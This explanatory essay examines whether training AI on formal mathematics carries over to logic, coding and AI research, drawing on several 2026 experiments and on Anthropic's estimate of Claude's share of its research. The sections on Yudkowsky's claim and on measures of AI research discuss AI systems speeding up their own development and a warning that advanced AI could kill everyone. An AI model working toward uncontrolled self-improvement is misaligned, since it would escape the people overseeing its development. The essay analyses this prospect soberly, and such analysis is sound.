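In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for individual steps of logic. Suppose a model is told that all managers have access to a building and that Alex isn't a manager, and it concludes that Alex has no access. The checker takes the stated facts, adds the opposite of the conclusion, and looks for a contradiction. It finds none, since Alex might have access as an engineer, so the step fails. Steps that pass earn most of the reward, and a right answer earns credit only for the steps it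 depends on. The models improved on the set of logic problems they had trained on and on two others, one of which required rules of inference that the training hadn't covered. The skill therefore carried over to some extent, but only to other logic problems.

*PhysProver* (2026) trained a model to prove physics statements in Lean, then tested it on 244 mathematical statements. The model did better on problems of medium difficulty and worse on those from the AIME. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports that training on Lean-specific material "reactivates" general tool use in Goedel-Prover, a model specialised for formal proofs. If that word is accurate, the training restored an ability that the model already had.

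In what may be the most instructive case, the training went wrong. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, taught a small model to refute false statements, which they made by removing a condition from a true theorem. For example, the sum of two even numbers is even, but this becomes false if only the first number has to be even. The numbers 2 and 1 are then a counterexample, which a short Python program verifies by checking that 2 is even and 2 + 1 is not.

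After being trained to imitate counterexamples, the model was slightly better at refuting false statements. But when given true theorems, it recognised none of them as true, down from 27% before training. Every statement in its training had been false, so it had learned to offer a counterexample to anything.

Reinforcement learning repaired this, but how well depended on the scoring. When an answer earned a point only for making the claim's conclusion false, the model recognised 65% of true theorems. A second scoring rule also gave 0.35 points for a well-formed answer that met the remaining conditions without refuting the claim, and deducted 0.30 for giving up. The model trained with this rule was just as good at refuting false statements, the task it was trained on, but recognised only 34% of the true ones, presumably because it had learned to offer an answer rather than give up. The researchers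 also report gains on standard mathematics tests, but they didn't test other subjects.

These experiments do not compare two copies of a model, one trained only on formal proof and the other on something else, on work such as designing an experiment or finding a bug in a large program. That comparison matters most for judging whether progress in formal mathematics speeds up other fields.

### Larger models and longer tasks

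Most of these models have 4 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models are thought to have. Larger models may gain more. In Cheng's experiment, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version on AIME problems when given 64 attempts, but the 32-billion-parameter one never did, which suggests the larger model learned more from its training.

Another limitation is that nearly all the tests consist of short, self-contained questions with one right answer, which researchers choose because they are easy to mark. Such questions resemble mathematics even when the subject is medicine. As a result, we know least about whether mathematical skill carries over to the work that is hardest to mark, which makes up most of science.

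*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) comes closer to real work, though it involves programming rather than mathematics. The researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. The model improved by between 4.7 and 20 points on six outside tests. On the longest tasks, software projects that take hours, its completion rate rose from one in 20 to five in 20. After comparing its work before and after training, the researchers concluded that it had mostly learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new facts about programming.

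A habit of finishing work could be useful in almost any field. Training on mathematics might teach part of it, such as checking a result. But a solution to a contest problem takes only a few pages, and solving thousands of these problems probably doesn't teach a model to keep a project organized for several hours. The study also included no copy of the model trained on other material, so it can't show that the tasks had to be about programming.

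### Yudkowsky's claim

In a post that thezvi quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, added that this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI.

He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment. Weapons need about 90%, so the uranium isn't an immediate danger. The worry is that the company now has a production line that may soon produce something worse.

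Yudkowsky also anticipated the objection that AI companies choose famous problems that happen to suit AI. He said that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, so nobody could have selected it afterwards. This is a good answer to the charge of choosing convenient problems within mathematics, but a weaker one to the charge of choosing a convenient field, because people had also explained in advance why mathematics would suit AI.

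Yudkowsky's claim that the training methods generalise is easy to confuse with the claim that mathematical skill carries over. He says a company could use the methods to train an AI system on AI research directly, even if the system had never learned any mathematics. The small experiments above neither support nor refute this, though the models that learned zebra puzzles only by practising them are good evidence that the training method works on new subjects. They are poor evidence that mathematical skill carries over.

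Mathematics can still deserve some of the credit when methods developed for it are used on other tasks. For example, the training method GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper on training models to do mathematics, and researchers now use it for logic, science and programming. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Hilton suggests that such general research discoveries, along with prestige, are probably the main reason AI companies have concentrated on mathematics. He adds that work on other AI abilities would bring much the same benefits.

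Ideas in AI research can be much slower to test than mathematical ones, and the results less conclusive, as the experiment with counterexamples illustrates. Checking one counterexample typically took 0.13 seconds, so a single computer could check about 650,000 a day. Testing whether a change to the scoring rule improved the model took a training run of about nine hours, roughly 245,000 times as long, even though the model was small and trained on one graphics card. The researchers also repeated their runs to make sure that the result wasn't luck, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one.

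Other parts of AI research are quick to test, such as making code run faster, which AlphaEvolve has already done for Google. A commenter on Hilton's essay thought that if AI systems learn to check informal proofs reliably, the same ability might let them check software and other work that isn't formal but is fairly easy to judge. Hilton replied that he still expected the vaguer tasks to lag. Another commenter pointed out that a system can fail at a proof and try again without doing any harm, which is true of very few real-world jobs.

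The story of the proof itself includes a small example of uneven skill. According to thezvi, someone asked Claude for the probability of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window. Claude put it at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It later recognised that it should have taken the question as a hint that the proof might already exist. Forecasts can be tested too, but each question yields only one result, often after a long wait.

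### Measures of AI research

If the methods generalise as easily as Yudkowsky fears, AI research should be speeding up. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

However, the company found no sustained twofold acceleration. The bottleneck formula shows why the two findings are compatible. If 26% of the work took no time, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to make half the work instant. Supervision reduces the gain further, though Claude may do useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

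In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, also from September, the technology writer Ramez Naam looked at OpenAI's results and concluded that performance on real research tasks had been flat. This is consistent with Anthropic's index, because a company can hand over far more of its routine work to AI in six months without the AI getting better at the hardest tasks.

Both measures fit Hilton's expectation of uneven progress better than they fit a general breakthrough, but a rise from under 1% to 26% in half a year isn't slow. Both measures are also older than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Yudkowsky's claim was about what would follow it.

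Even a modest acceleration could grow if each AI system helped to build a better one, as long as research didn't get harder too quickly. As a hypothetical example, suppose each new model makes research 1.35 times as fast as the last one did, but the next improvement takes 1.5 times as much research. Each generation then takes 1.5/1.35 = 1.11 times as long as the one before, so progress slows down. If the next improvement takes only 1.2 times as much research, each generation takes 0.89 times as long, and progress keeps accelerating. The share of research that AI leads is therefore not enough to predict whether progress will accelerate.

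### Why progress at the same time proves little

In 2026 AI systems improved at mathematics, programming and AI research at the same time. This timing alone doesn't show that the progress in mathematics helped the other two. Claude's share of Anthropic's research had reached 26% by August, before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so neither result can have caused that rise.

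Earlier training on mathematics could have contributed, but AI companies were also using more computing power, larger models, better training methods and far more practice material for programming. Each of these would raise scores in several subjects at once, even if practice in one subject did nothing for the others.

Yin and colleagues could separate the effect of mathematics from that of further training in general only because they had trained a second copy of the model on chat. The public usually sees only one copy of a frontier model, trained on many kinds of tasks, so outsiders usually can't make the same comparison.

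A developer could test for carry-over by training two large models with the same amount of computing. One model's training would include mathematics and formal proof, and the other's would replace them with more programming or science. If the first model did better on real research tasks that involve no mathematics, that would be direct evidence of carry-over at the scale that matters. Hilton, who thought such carry-over might already be visible in today's reasoning models, said he had not looked at the results of experiments that remove one ingredient from training in this way.
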